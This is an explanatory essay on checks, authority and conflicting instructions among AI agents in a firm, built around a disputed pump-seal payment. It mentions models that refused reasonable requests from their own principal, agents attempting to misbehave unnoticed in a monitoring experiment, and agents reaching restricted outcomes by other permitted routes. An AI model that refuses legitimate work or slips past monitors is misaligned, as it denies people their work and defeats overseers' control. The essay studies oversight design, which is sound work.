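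For the pump seals, it is therefore better to send the order back for the missing quote first, and to refuse payment only if the buying agent resubmits it without the quote.

### A team of rivals

Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026), in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, describe a system in commercial use in which critic agents can reject other agents' work. It analyses financial data for customers of their company, Isotopes AI, and has more than 50 specialised agents. A job goes through four stages:

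1. A planner agent writes the steps and the tests that the result must pass, and the user approves both.
2. Writer agents produce code, and a separate program runs it on the customer's data.
3. Critic agents compare the result with the tests. If one rejects it, the team tries again under the same plan.
4. If the team keeps failing, the matter goes to the user. Policy violations and critics who contradict each other also go to a human.

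No writer can declare its own work finished. Writers and critics use models from different vendors to make shared-cause misses less likely.

In one job, the system had to match nine invoices with a company's recorded expenses. The code critic rejected results that lacked invoice numbers, dates or dollar totals. One set of invoices took four attempts. Without the critic, the program would have run normally and produced a plausible match rate from incomplete data.

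Vijayaraghavan and colleagues examined 522 customer sessions. The work passed on the first attempt in 130 of them. The critics for code and charts resolved 344 of the other 392, or 87.8%. A final critic, which compared the whole output with the user's request, resolved 7 of the 48 still unresolved, or 14.6%. Users rejected the results of the remaining 41 sessions, 7.9% of the total.

The 87.8% is only an approximate detection rate, because Vijayaraghavan and colleagues count a session as containing an error whenever a critic intervened. A critic that rejected good work and then accepted the second version would be credited with catching an error. They acknowledge that they did not measure wrong rejections. They also treat a result as correct unless the user rejected it, though users can miss errors too.

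The paper multiplies the three stages' failure rates, gets 7.8%, and notes that this matches the 7.9% of sessions that users rejected. The two figures would match whether or not the critics err independently, because each rate covers only the sessions that the previous stage let through. The product therefore has to equal the final share, apart from rounding.

Retries took 38.6% of the computing credits and 21.8% of the processing time in the 392 sessions that needed them. The 109 sessions with six or more retries used 68% of the credits spent on retries. Limiting retries would therefore save a good deal of computing, but it would also send more cases to the user.

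In a comparison on the invoice task, a single agent found the true $40 discrepancy in 6 of 10 trials, and the full system found it in 18 of 20. With so few trials, the gap could be chance. When Vijayaraghavan and colleagues asked the single agent to verify five correct answers, it changed three to wrong ones. The forced double-check in Anthropic's shop trial worked better, but it also required new research.

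The critics can veto work but have no separate reporting line. The planner writes the tests they apply, and the user who approves those tests is also the customer for the work. The level above the team receives only the approved result, not the failed attempts. If the pump-seal company copied this design, its audit committee would need the session log, because an order that passed on the fourth attempt may deserve further review.

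### Counting who has to act together

A company can give its checking agent a veto on paper while the payment agent remains able to pay without it. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, published in September, offer a method for finding out. They use "principal" for anyone whose action or approval counts, including the agent that carries out the work. The method has three steps:

1. List the outcomes that matter. An outcome is a result, such as money arriving in a client's account. Requesting and approving the payment are contributions to it.
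2. For each outcome, find the smallest groups of principals that can bring it about. A group qualifies only if it would fail without any one of its members.
3. Count the members of the smallest group. If the answer is one, somebody can act alone.

Their example is a bank that wants to compensate a client.

| System | Groups that can pay the client | How many must act together |
|---|---|---|
| A: the case handler has no access to payments | None | Not defined |
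| B: the case handler can pay directly | Case handler | 1 |
| C: the case handler can only request a payment, and a payment reviewer can only approve it | Case handler with payment reviewer | 2 |

System B can do something that system A cannot. System C can do the same things as B, but nobody in it can pay the client alone. This arrangement is called authority separation, in which an outcome requires several principals to act together. Chen and colleagues measure it for a whole system by averaging the number of principals required over all the outcomes the system can bring about.

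They also score each principal. For principal *p* and outcome *x*, let *d*(*p*, *x*) be the size of the smallest qualifying group that includes *p*. With *N* outcomes on the list, the score is

*a*(*p*) = (1/*N*) · Σ 1/*d*(*p*, *x*)

An outcome adds 1 to a principal's score if the principal can bring it about alone, 1/2 if the principal needs one partner, 1/3 if the principal needs two, and nothing if the principal cannot take part. The case handler therefore scores 0 in system A, 1 in B and 1/2 in C.

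Chen and colleagues applied this to coding agents, using a list of 599 outcomes such as reading a file of passwords or deleting a file outside the project. When OpenAI's Codex has to ask the user for approval, its assistant can bring about 318 outcomes alone and 279 together with the user. The other two are out of reach. Its score is

(318 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.764

The user's score is (279/2)/599, or 0.233. The scores of a system's principals need not add up to 1, because each score measures what that principal could do, not its share of a fixed total.

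### Thirteen configurations

The study covered three products: Codex, the open-source OpenCode, and Google's Gemini CLI. Each has several settings. Gemini CLI has four and can add an AI reviewer to any of them. The table shows how many of the 599 outcomes need one, two or three principals.

| Setting | One | Two | Three | Out of reach | Average needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, approval by the user or by an AI reviewer (two settings) | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 | 1.47 |
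| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, Build or Plan (two settings) | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 1.00 |
| Gemini, Default | 79 | 473 | 0 | 47 | 1.86 |
| Gemini, Default with AI reviewer | 11 | 68 | 473 | 47 | 2.84 |
| Gemini, Auto-edit | 170 | 382 | 0 | 47 | 1.69 |
| Gemini, Auto-edit with AI reviewer | 11 | 159 | 382 | 47 | 2.67 |
| Gemini, Yolo | 545 | 7 | 0 | 47 | 1.01 |
| Gemini, Yolo with AI reviewer | 11 | 534 | 7 | 47 | 1.99 |
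| Gemini, Plan | 69 | 7 | 0 | 523 | 1.09 |
| Gemini, Plan with AI reviewer | 11 | 58 | 7 | 523 | 1.95 |

"Full Access" adds only two outcomes to those Codex can reach, but it also removes the reviewer from the 279 outcomes that needed one, so the assistant can bring about everything on the list alone.

OpenCode's Plan setting restricts ordinary file editing, but the agent, acting alone, can still bring about the same 537 outcomes as in the Build setting because other permitted routes lead to them. Gemini's Plan setting blocks the routes themselves, which cuts the reachable outcomes from 552 to 76. A company that wants to know what a restriction achieves therefore has to check which outcomes the agent can still reach rather than rely on the setting's name.

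Gemini's AI reviewer increases the number of required participants by an average of 0.98 in the three main settings, but it doesn't make any outcome impossible. Only 11 outcomes bypass the reviewer, because they are complete before the review begins.

The AI reviewer in Codex can also act. Chen and colleagues found 134 outcomes that it could bring about on its own. Of these, 104 only involved reading, but the other 30 included changes to the state of running programs. A reviewer that can make such changes needs a checker for the same reason as one that gives orders.

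These counts show what is possible in particular versions of the products, not how likely it is. If Chen and colleagues overlooked a route, an outcome may need fewer participants than the table shows. All outcomes have equal weight, so reading a log counts as much as deleting a database. A company could give the worst outcomes more weight, or list the ones that somebody can bring about alone.

### More agents with the same authority

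Adding agents to a system does not necessarily add checks. When Codex's assistant starts further assistants, each gets the same score as the original, 0.764 or 1.000 depending on the setting. In OpenCode, an agent for exploring code can bring about all 537 reachable outcomes alone. Chen and colleagues call this authority replication, meaning that an added agent can bring about the same outcome alone, so the outcome requires no more than it did before. Not every added agent replicates authority. One of Gemini's helper agents, which investigates code, scores 0.115, and another, which answers questions about the tool, scores 0.

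Suppose the pump-seal company adds a second payment agent for busy days. If the checking agent's veto is a setting in the first payment agent's software, the second one can pay suppliers without approval. If the bank releases money only with the checking agent's signature, the veto covers both payment agents and any the company adds later.

*L3M* (2026), a design for agents that extend their own abilities, builds in some separation. An agent can grant powers to the agents it creates but never to itself, and an agent that prepares a letter cannot deliver it. In another pattern, which *L3M* does not require, one party writes a program, a gatekeeper approves that exact version, and a different party runs it. A payment system could adopt this pattern by tying each approval to one amount and one bank account, so that any change requires a new approval.

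### Reviewers who approve almost everything

Suppose large payments need a second approval. The company could get it from the deputy to the head of operations, from a copy of the payment agent, or from a checking agent that answers to the audit committee. In all three cases, two principals must act together. Chen and colleagues say they count each reviewer separately, however independent or diligent it is. Their counts are identical for the two Codex approval settings, although a human reviews the work in one and an AI model in the other.

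Human and AI reviewers can differ widely in what they catch. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. In each session, the experiment replaced the wording of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while an AI classifier blocked 89.0% of them. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

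Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, though most of those requests are probably harmless.

The experiment also allows an estimate of what a second reviewer would add. The testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed. If every command had needed approval from both, together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. By Chen and colleagues' count, the number of required participants would rise from two to three, but the share of dangerous commands that got through would barely change. This estimate assumes that the testers would have reviewed just as carelessly alongside a classifier.

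Anthropic published these figures to justify making the classifier the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, and all the planted commands were dangerous, so the experiment does not measure how often the classifier stops safe commands.

People seem to review more carefully when the question is larger. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for individual permissions. Some of those rejections are probably about preference rather than safety. Still, the pump-seal company would do better to have a human approve each new supplier than sign off on every payment.

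## Conflicting instructions from different principals

At two o'clock on Friday, the operations department tells the payment agent to pay the pump-seal supplier by five. At three, an inspector who works for the audit committee tells it to hold the payment, because no one has yet found the message that the buying agent supposedly sent to another supplier. The payment agent has access to the company's bank account, so it could follow either order.

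### Four kinds of conflict

The agent cannot both pay and hold, but its best next step depends on what the two sides disagree about.

The principals may disagree about the goal. Operations wants the seals to arrive, and the inspector wants to avoid paying for a bad order. Sometimes one action serves both goals. For example, the agent could ask the supplier to ship the seals now and accept payment on Monday, which would give the inspector time to phone the other supplier.

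A conflict over scope is about what an instruction covers. The inspector may mean only this invoice or everything the company owes the supplier, including payment for a batch of gaskets that nobody has questioned. Asking the inspector settles this if the answer arrives before five.

In a conflict over authority, the head of operations replies that inspectors may demand records but have no power to stop payments. The agent needs a list of who may decide what, because it cannot settle a question of authority by reasoning further about pump seals. Only the board can write a list that binds both chains. The agent also needs a way to confirm that the message came from the inspector.

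A conflict over stopping differs from the others because the agent cannot avoid choosing by waiting. If it does nothing, it is following the inspector's order, and after five o'clock it has disobeyed operations. Stop orders also protect the company from faults in the agent. An agent with poor judgement would use the same judgement to decide whether a stop order was justified, so somebody must be able to stop it without first persuading it.

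### Four precedence rules

A precedence rule, fixed in advance, determines whose instruction prevails. The table applies four such rules to the disputed payment.

| Rule | What the agent does at five o'clock | Where the rule works well |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rank, with oversight above operations | Holds | One side is clearly entitled to the last word |
| Division by subject | Depends on whose subject the payment is | The two sides rarely decide about the same action |
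| Latest instruction | Holds, unless operations writes again | One principal changes their mind |
| Most cautious instruction | Holds | Waiting is cheap and mistakes are hard to undo |

A fixed ranking of principals fails when the higher-ranked one gives an order outside its role. If the inspector ranks higher and names a different supplier, the agent has to obey, and the inspector ends up making purchasing decisions. Ranking operations higher would be worse, because the department could end any hold by objecting to it.

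Dividing authority by subject can prevent conflicting instructions, but only when each decision falls under one subject. Suppose operations decides what to buy and when to pay, while the audit committee decides whether the evidence for a payment is good enough. Whether to pay for the seals at five is a question of both timing and evidence, so both sides can claim it. Other decisions may be assigned to neither side, such as whether to accept a supplier's request to send the money to a new bank account.

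Under the latest-instruction rule, a principal can win a dispute by giving the last order before the agent acts. For example, if operations repeats its order to pay at 4:59, just before the deadline, the agent makes the payment even though operations has added no new facts. If both principals use software to send their orders, the one with the faster connection may win.

The company can usually reverse the consequences of following the most cautious instruction. If the agent holds a payment, the company can still pay the supplier on Monday, but it may never recover money sent to a fraudulent one. Following the most cautious instruction fails when the delay itself causes harm, for instance if the invoice is for the factory's fire insurance and the cover lapses at five. The agent also wrongly holds more payments as the number of principals grows. If five principals each object to 2% of correct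 payments, and their mistakes are unrelated, the agent holds almost 10% of the correct payments.

All the company's agents need the same rule for resolving conflicting instructions, whichever rule it chooses. Otherwise the payment agent may pay for an order that the buying agent has just cancelled. The crews in the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen similarly followed different sources of instructions.

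### OpenAI's chain of command

The companies that train the models have their own precedence rules. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, a chain of command ranks instructions by where they come from. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the order since September 2025 has been:

1. root, for rules that nobody can override in a conversation;
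2. system, for further rules from OpenAI;
3. developer, for the business that builds a product on the model;
4. user, for whoever uses the product;
5. guideline, for default behaviour that the others can change.

The details below come from the October 2025 edition. The current edition dates from 18 August 2026, but the notes on that update and on the December 2025 one list no change to the chain of command. They mostly concern teenagers, false premises and how the model describes its own abilities.

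When two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one prevails. Quoted text, attachments and tool outputs have no authority by default, so the model should treat any instructions in them as information. OpenAI added in October 2025 that a model may sometimes give weight to instructions in a tool's output, if the user would want this and doing so has no unintended side effects.

For the pump-seal company, this means that the way the two orders reach the payment agent can decide the dispute.

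| How the orders arrive | Which one prevails |
|---|---|
| Both as user messages | The later one |
| Operations writes as a user, and the developer's instructions require the agent to obey the inspector's holds | The hold |
| Operations writes as a user, and the inspector sends an email that the agent opens with a tool | The payment, unless a principal has told the agent to obey such emails |

An engineer who connects the inspector by email because it is easiest puts the audit committee at the bottom of the ranking. The authority of instructions from other agents also depends on the channel. An orchestrator has a user's authority when it writes to the payment agent in the user role, but none when it comments in a shared document.

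The *Model Spec* forbids a model to pursue self-preservation or evade shutdown. An agent should also stay within the scope its user has agreed to and prefer reversible actions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* treats controlling side effects as part of how an agent fills in details that its instructions leave open. This guidance favours holding the payment while the agent asks a question, but it does not establish whether the inspector had the right to order a hold.

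These are statements of intent. OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use do not yet fully reflect the document. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the tests OpenAI published in March 2026 to measure how well its models follow it.

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 21 January 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. It names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users. Claude should generally trust them in that order, but the order is not strict. For example, an operator cannot remove certain protections for users, and an operator who asks for something clearly harmful loses trust.

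The constitution addresses the payment agent's problem more directly than the *Model Spec* does. When several people or AI agents act as users, the operator can tell Claude how to rank them and can limit each one's authority to certain matters. Askell and colleagues give the example of one user in charge of a project's design and another in charge of its resources, and compare this to the norms of a complex human organisation. The pump-seal company could therefore state in its operator instructions that operations decides on orders and the audit committee's inspector decides on holds.

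An AI agent can be one of Claude's principals, but an agent that is not a principal can only supply information. When an agent passes on an approval it could not have given itself, Claude should treat the message as a report that somebody approved, and should check it if the action is consequential or irreversible. So if the orchestrator writes at 4:30 that the inspector has released the payment, a payment agent built on Claude should look for the inspector's release rather than rely on the message. Claude should also be sceptical of appeals to urgency, including when the order has a five o'clock deadline.

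Claude may object to being stopped or corrected, but it should not undermine a legitimate principal's ability to stop or correct it. Where principals disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say by default. This settles disputes over control of the model, but it does not provide timely decisions on ordinary business disputes, such as whether a manufacturer should pay for two hundred pump seals.

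Neither document has a satisfactory rule for two legitimate chains of equal rank. OpenAI's tie-break is to follow the latest instruction, which lets a chain prevail by writing last. Anthropic lets the operator divide authority, and leaves the matter to Claude's judgement if the operator has said nothing or has given two users power over the same action. Neither document specifies whether "stop" overrides "continue" when the orders come from equals.

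### Tests with users of different rank

The payment agent may not follow even a clear rule. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Muses-Bench, a set of tests published in April and since extended to newer models. In one of the tests, people in an invented company send requests to the same assistant. Each person has an authority level, from 1 for an intern to 9 or 10 for a chief executive. The chief executive might order that development of a new product stop while an engineer asks the assistant to continue it. The assistant sees all the requests at once, lists the ones it accepts, and carries them out.

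The score for choosing requests, known as *F*₁, penalises wrong acceptances and wrong refusals:

*F*₁ = 2 × (valid requests accepted) / (all requests accepted + all valid requests)

If three requests are valid and the assistant accepts those three and one other, it scores 6/7, or 86%. A second score measures how accurately it carries out the requests, using requirements that a program can check, such as a limit of 100 words. The study covered 26 models, including these:

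| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3% | 93.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 89.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 94.5% | 87.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 82.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8% | 29.8% |

The best models nearly always choose correctly, but accuracy does not improve steadily from one release to the next, as the four GPT models show. GPT-5.2 did badly largely because it accepted fewer than half of the requests it should have followed. A company that changes the model behind its payment agent therefore has to repeat its own tests.

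Most models carried out requests less accurately when the requests conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 94.2% to 86.8%, GLM-5.3 from 94.2% to 91.2%, and the older Claude Haiku 4.5 from 86% to 62%. To test whether the conflict caused the whole drop, Yang, Zhu and colleagues gave four models only the requests of the highest-ranking people, one person at a time. Qwen3-30B improved by 11.0 points and GPT-4o-mini by 5.8. GPT-5.2 did not clearly change and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got worse by 7.1 points, so competing requests do not seem to have caused those two models' mistakes.

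The researchers also tried putting the precedence rule in the prompt, along with a list of confirmed identities and authority levels. Qwen3-30B gained 7.3 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 5.8, while the changes for the other two models could be chance. When a program deleted the lower-ranking people's requests before the model saw them, GPT-4o-mini gained 15.3 points and Qwen3-30B lost 5.2, though Qwen3-30B's loss could be chance. Deleting a request also deletes any useful facts in it, which may be why the deletions did not help both models.

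In one variant, the person with the most junior job title had the highest authority, and the models were told that authority followed responsibility for the task. The inspector's position is similar, since the inspector may be junior to the head of operations in everything except the power to hold a payment. Three of the four models did as well as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6.7 points lower, which suggests that the titles had some influence on it.

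Inspectors also need records. In another test, an assistant guarded confidential data while authorised and unauthorised people asked for it, some falsely claiming permission. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9% for protecting the data but only 60.4% for serving the people entitled to it. GPT-5.2 scored 99.5% for serving authorised people when each was alone with it, but 60.3% when unauthorised people were also making requests. An agent that outsiders often try to trick might therefore refuse an inspector's requests for records too.

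These tests used invented companies and people, and the correct answer in every conflict was to follow the higher authority. They do not cover conflicts between principals of equal authority.

### Twelve levels of privilege

*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested much longer rankings. Its benchmark, ManyIH-Bench, has 853 tasks, 427 on writing code and 426 on following instructions in settings taken from 46 real agents. Each competing instruction has a privilege number, and the one with the lower number takes priority. If two conflicting instructions have the same number, the later one takes priority, as in the *Model Spec*.

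A coding task has 12 style instructions with up to 12 levels of privilege. One instruction may require indenting with two spaces, another with four, and a third with tabs. On average, six of the 12 instructions still apply after conflicts are resolved by privilege level. The model passes only if it follows every instruction that still applies and its program works.

| Model | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
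| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 34.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 31.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.1% |

These scores are much lower than the over 99% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 on some tests with two levels, but much of the difference could come from the pass mark, which requires a model to obey every winning instruction in a task. A model that obeys each one 90% of the time would pass about 53% of tasks with six winning instructions and about 25% of tasks with 13, which is roughly the average number in the instruction-following half. A payment agent with only one conflict to resolve has a much easier task.

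The number of conflicts also matters by itself. Zhang and colleagues kept the number of winning instructions constant and raised the number of levels from 6, with no conflicts, to 12, with up to 11 conflicts. Across this range, the share of tasks passed fell by 6.8 percentage points for one small Qwen model and by 24.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. More reasoning helped GPT-5.4, which passed 15.5% of the coding tasks with no reasoning and 60.9% with a high reasoning setting.

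Some models were also sensitive to how the prompt expressed the ranking. When a higher number meant more privilege instead of less, GPT-5.4 lost 8.4 points on the coding tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.0. Changing the numbers by up to three, without changing their order, changed the results on at least 8% of tasks for five of six models. Some of that may be variation between runs. Still, a company would do better with two or three levels than with a numbered rank for every manager.

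The models in ManyIH-Bench date from early 2026 or before, and developers have since released stronger ones. The newer results in Muses-Bench suggest that the best models now handle simple rankings well.

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) studied agents' loyalty to a single principal when dealing with an outsider who wanted something else, such as a buyer trying to learn the lowest price a car's owner would accept. Of 13 models, nine failed in at most 19.5% of cases. Three failed in more than half, mainly because they refused reasonable requests from their own principal. A prompt with seven rules about loyalty kept the better models' failures to about 20% or less, but did not fix the three that refused too much.

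Operations might give its agents such a prompt for negotiating with suppliers. If the prompt does not name the inspector as a principal, an agent may withhold purchasing records from the inspector as it would from a supplier. This is an inference, since Li and Shi did not include an inspector.

### Two principals who pull one agent apart

Precedence rules matter less if the principals can offer the agent incentives that reflect how much they value each outcome. In *Common Agency* (1986), the economists Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston analysed what happens when several principals separately offer incentives to one agent whose actions affect them all.

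Suppose a human clerk decides when to pay the supplier and does not care about the date. Operations and the audit committee can each promise the clerk a bonus that depends on the date the clerk chooses.

| | Pay on Friday | Pay on Monday | Pay in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to operations | 1,000 | 700 | 0 |
| Value to the audit committee | 0 | 600 | 900 |
| Total value | 1,000 | 1,300 | 900 |
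| Bonus from operations | 600 | 300 | 0 |
| Bonus from the committee | 0 | 300 | 600 |
| Clerk's total bonus | 600 | 600 | 600 |

Monday is best for the company as a whole. With these bonuses the clerk earns 600 whichever date it chooses, so it may as well choose Monday. Operations then keeps 700 − 300 = 400. Getting Friday instead would require a Friday bonus slightly above 600, which would leave operations with slightly less than 400. The committee keeps 300 on Monday, and paying for a week's delay would not leave it with more. So neither side has a reason to change its offer, and the company gets the best date. But the two sides together pay 600 for a decision the clerk would have made for nothing if they had agreed beforehand.

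The result is worse if each side can reward only its favourite date. The committee would pay up to 900 for a week's delay, so operations wins by offering just over 900 for Friday. Nobody has offered anything for Monday, and the company loses 300 of value. Plain orders such as "pay by five" and "hold the payment" also leave out the compromise, even though both sides might prefer it to losing.

When principals cannot observe an agent's work, their separate pay offers may not lead to the efficient action. Bernheim and Whinston showed that such offers do so only if the principals, acting together, could get that action for no more than they would pay if they could observe the work. This condition usually fails when the agent dislikes risk and its pay depends partly on luck.

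An AI agent takes no bonus, but the two sides can still outbid each other with words. Operations marks its order urgent, the inspector replies in capital letters, and each learns which phrases work. Yang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that models without a clear rule may favour whoever sounds most assertive, though they did not test this separately. They write the agent's problem as choosing the action *a* that maximises

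Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*), where *a* must belong to the permitted set *F*

Here *U*ᵢ is how well the action satisfies principal *i*, and *w*ᵢ is that principal's weight. A company can treat the inspector's hold as extra weight on the inspector's side, but then a sufficiently urgent order from operations can outweigh it. If the hold instead removes the payment from *F*, urgency makes no difference, and the agent can choose the best remaining action, such as asking for payment on Monday.

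### One commander or two

Henri Fayol, a French engineer who ran a mining company, would have objected to the payment agent's position. In *General and Industrial Management* (1916), he argued that an employee should receive orders for any action from only one superior. He called this unity of command, and expected authority and discipline to suffer without it. The American engineer Frederick Taylor had instead recommended in *Shop Management* (1903) that each worker have eight specialised bosses, including one for speed and an inspector for quality. Their orders could easily conflict, since a worker can often meet the demand for speed by letting quality fall.

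Muses-Bench includes a rough test of Fayol's principle. In its meeting tests, an assistant has to find a time that suits several people. Yang, Zhu and colleagues ran the same cases again with one organiser who spoke for everyone and answered from their calendars. Success rates rose by 15 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model and on how much people revealed at the start. With full information, GPT-5.2's rate rose from 63.0% to 94.4%. But the organiser in the test already had every calendar. In a company, somebody has to collect and reconcile the conflicting demands before a single order can go out, and the score doesn't measure this work.

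The Red Army tried both arrangements. In 1918 it depended on tens of thousands of former Tsarist officers, who the Bolsheviks feared would change sides. Leon Trotsky, who ran the army, attached political commissars to the commanders and required a commissar to countersign orders. Under his instructions of April 1918, a commissar who thought an order militarily unwise had to let it proceed and report his objection to a higher council. He could hold the order back only if he had good grounds to think it counter-revolutionary. The instructions thus divided authority between commander and commissar by subject.

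Soviet leaders then moved towards a single commander in the 1920s, restored dual command during the purges of 1937, abolished it in August 1940 after heavy losses in the war with Finland, and restored it in July 1941, weeks after the German invasion. The 1941 decree made the commissar as responsible as the commander for carrying out the unit's combat mission, so the division by subject had largely disappeared.

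The fighting in Crimea in May 1942 showed how unclear responsibility could become. Lev Mekhlis, the army's chief political officer, represented the high command there and repeatedly interfered with the general in charge. When the Germans attacked, Mekhlis complained to Stalin about the general. Stalin replied that Mekhlis was behaving like an outside observer who bore no responsibility for the front. Soviet forces lost more than 150,000 men in under two weeks. Mekhlis had far more power than an ordinary commissar, so his case is extreme.

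On 9 October 1942, the Soviet leadership abolished the commissars and their countersignature. According to the decree, commanders had proved their loyalty, and keeping the commissars could hold back improvements in command. The army fought better in the following months, but it also had more experienced officers and better equipment by then, so nobody can tell how much the reform contributed. The timing of the earlier changes is more informative, because the leadership restored dual command when it distrusted its officers and dropped it when it worried more about poor performance in battle.

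Most of the former commissars became deputy commanders for political affairs, who took orders from the commander but still reported through the army's political administration. The separate reporting line continued after the countersignature ended, which fits a distinction Fayol himself made. He wanted inspectors to be independent of the people they inspected, but he warned against inspectors who start to manage a department without being responsible for its results.

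A company can get closer to this than the Red Army could, because an officer who wants to hold back a commander's order has to tell somebody. At the pump-seal company, the inspector can stop a payment without giving the payment agent any orders. The inspector sets a hold in the bank's approval system, and the bank refuses the payment whatever the agent does. The agent still takes orders only from operations. When the payment fails, it tells the head of operations that the audit committee has placed a hold and asks whether the supplier would accept payment on Monday. The head of operations and the inspector then have to settle the matter between themselves, so the company still needs a rule for who can lift the hold and when.

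## Rules for deciding when two chains disagree

By half past four on Friday, the head of operations and the inspector have both read the file on the pump seals, and the message to the other supplier is still missing. The head of operations thinks the price is fair and wants the bank to pay. The inspector wants to keep the hold until someone phones the other supplier. The two chains now disagree on the same evidence, and the payment agent cannot settle the disagreement.

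The company can let either chain stop an action, stop it only if both agree, or have a third party decide when they disagree.

### The three rules in numbers

This example uses invented numbers for a system large enough to show how often each rule goes wrong. The system's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are bad, and two chains check every action. Each chain misses 10% of the bad actions and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones, and the two chains' errors are unrelated.

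If either chain may stop an action, a bad action gets through only when both chains miss it, which happens 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 times a day, or once every ten days. But the rule also stops every good action that at least one chain flags by mistake. The probability of this is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, which results in about 974 false stops a day.

If both chains must agree to stop an action, the system stops a bad action with probability 0.9², or 81%, so 1.9 bad actions get through each day. Both chains wrongly flag the same good action 0.25% of the time, which causes about 25 false stops.

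The two rules give different results only when the chains disagree. This happens about 951 times a day, and fewer than two of those cases concern a bad action.

| Rule | Bad actions that get through | False stops | Disputes to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain alone | 1.0 | 500 | None |
| Either may stop | 0.1 | 974 | None |
| Both must agree | 1.9 | 25 | None |
| Third party who is always right | 0.1 | 25 | 951 |
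| Third party with the chains' own error rates | 0.28 | 72 | 951 |

The last row amounts to a majority vote of three if the third party's errors are also unrelated to the others'. Even a perfect third party cannot catch bad actions that both chains missed, because the chains don't disagree about them.

A third party who approved every disputed action would be right 99.8% of the time. This would have the same effect as blocking an action only when both chains flag it, but the company would also be paying for a reviewer. The share of correct decisions is therefore a poor measure of the reviewer's work. A better measure would be how often the reviewer blocks planted faults that only one chain flags.

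Without a third party to settle disagreements, the company has to compare the cost of false stops with the cost of missed bad actions. Letting either chain stop an action catches 1.8 more bad actions a day but adds 949 false stops, or about 527 for each extra bad action caught. If a false stop costs 5 in staff time and delay, the rule is worth using when a bad action would cost more than about 2,600. A company that can reduce the cost of a false stop can justify letting either chain stop more kinds of action.

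Correlated errors change these figures. If the chains' misses have the correlation of 0.44 that Kohli measured between language models, letting either chain stop an action allows about 0.5 bad actions a day through instead of 0.1. Assuming that false alarms are equally correlated, this rule causes 765 false stops. Requiring both chains to agree to stop an action allows 1.5 bad actions through and causes 234 false stops.

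The chains now disagree only 532 times a day, so a third party has less work, but even a perfect third party would let through five times as many bad actions as before. A falling number of disputes may therefore mean that the chains have begun to make the same mistakes.

### How many disputes people can review

Reviewing 951 disputes a day at five minutes each would take 79 hours, the full working time of ten people. Nobody seems to have measured how many alerts about AI agents a trained reviewer can judge well in a day. The nearest figures come from cybersecurity. Srikumar and Nguyen report that analysts there face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical ones. They also report that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. Alerts about agents may take longer to judge, since a reviewer often needs to know the business to tell a defensible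 decision from a bad one.

Tired reviewers could make the third party almost useless. Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the third party caught disputed bad actions at that rate, about 1.7 bad actions a day would get through, nearly as many as when both chains must agree. This is a pessimistic case, since the testers were not protecting their own projects.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this effect for software that decides which of an agent's actions to send to a human. The model assumes that each extra request makes the reviewer less reliable. Under that assumption, the system was safest when the software sent only some of the actions rather than all of them. The study used real data on the actions but no human reviewers, so the best number to send depends on how quickly real reviewers tire.

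*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which agents tried to misbehave without being noticed. Carefully selecting which cases to send to humans also helped here, raising the detection rate by about 15% over having humans review everything, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Even that rate produces 10,000 false alarms per million harmless actions.

Hiring may not keep up with the growth in disputes. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which covers areas such as patent examination and court filings, argues that new staff add capacity linearly at best, while the work can grow at a compound rate. Suppose ten reviewers are just enough today, the company hires five more each year, and the number of disputes doubles each year. After three years, it has 25 reviewers and enough work for 80. The argument is strongest where outsiders can submit as much as they like, but a company that decides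 how many agents it runs can also slow them down when the queue gets too long.

The company can also shorten the queue by making the chains more accurate. If each chain wrongly flagged 1% of good actions instead of 5%, without missing more bad ones, there would be about 200 disputes a day, which two or three people could review. The company could also reserve human review for the largest payments and settle the other disputes with a fixed rule. If the largest payments make up 5% of the disputes, one person can review all of them in four hours.

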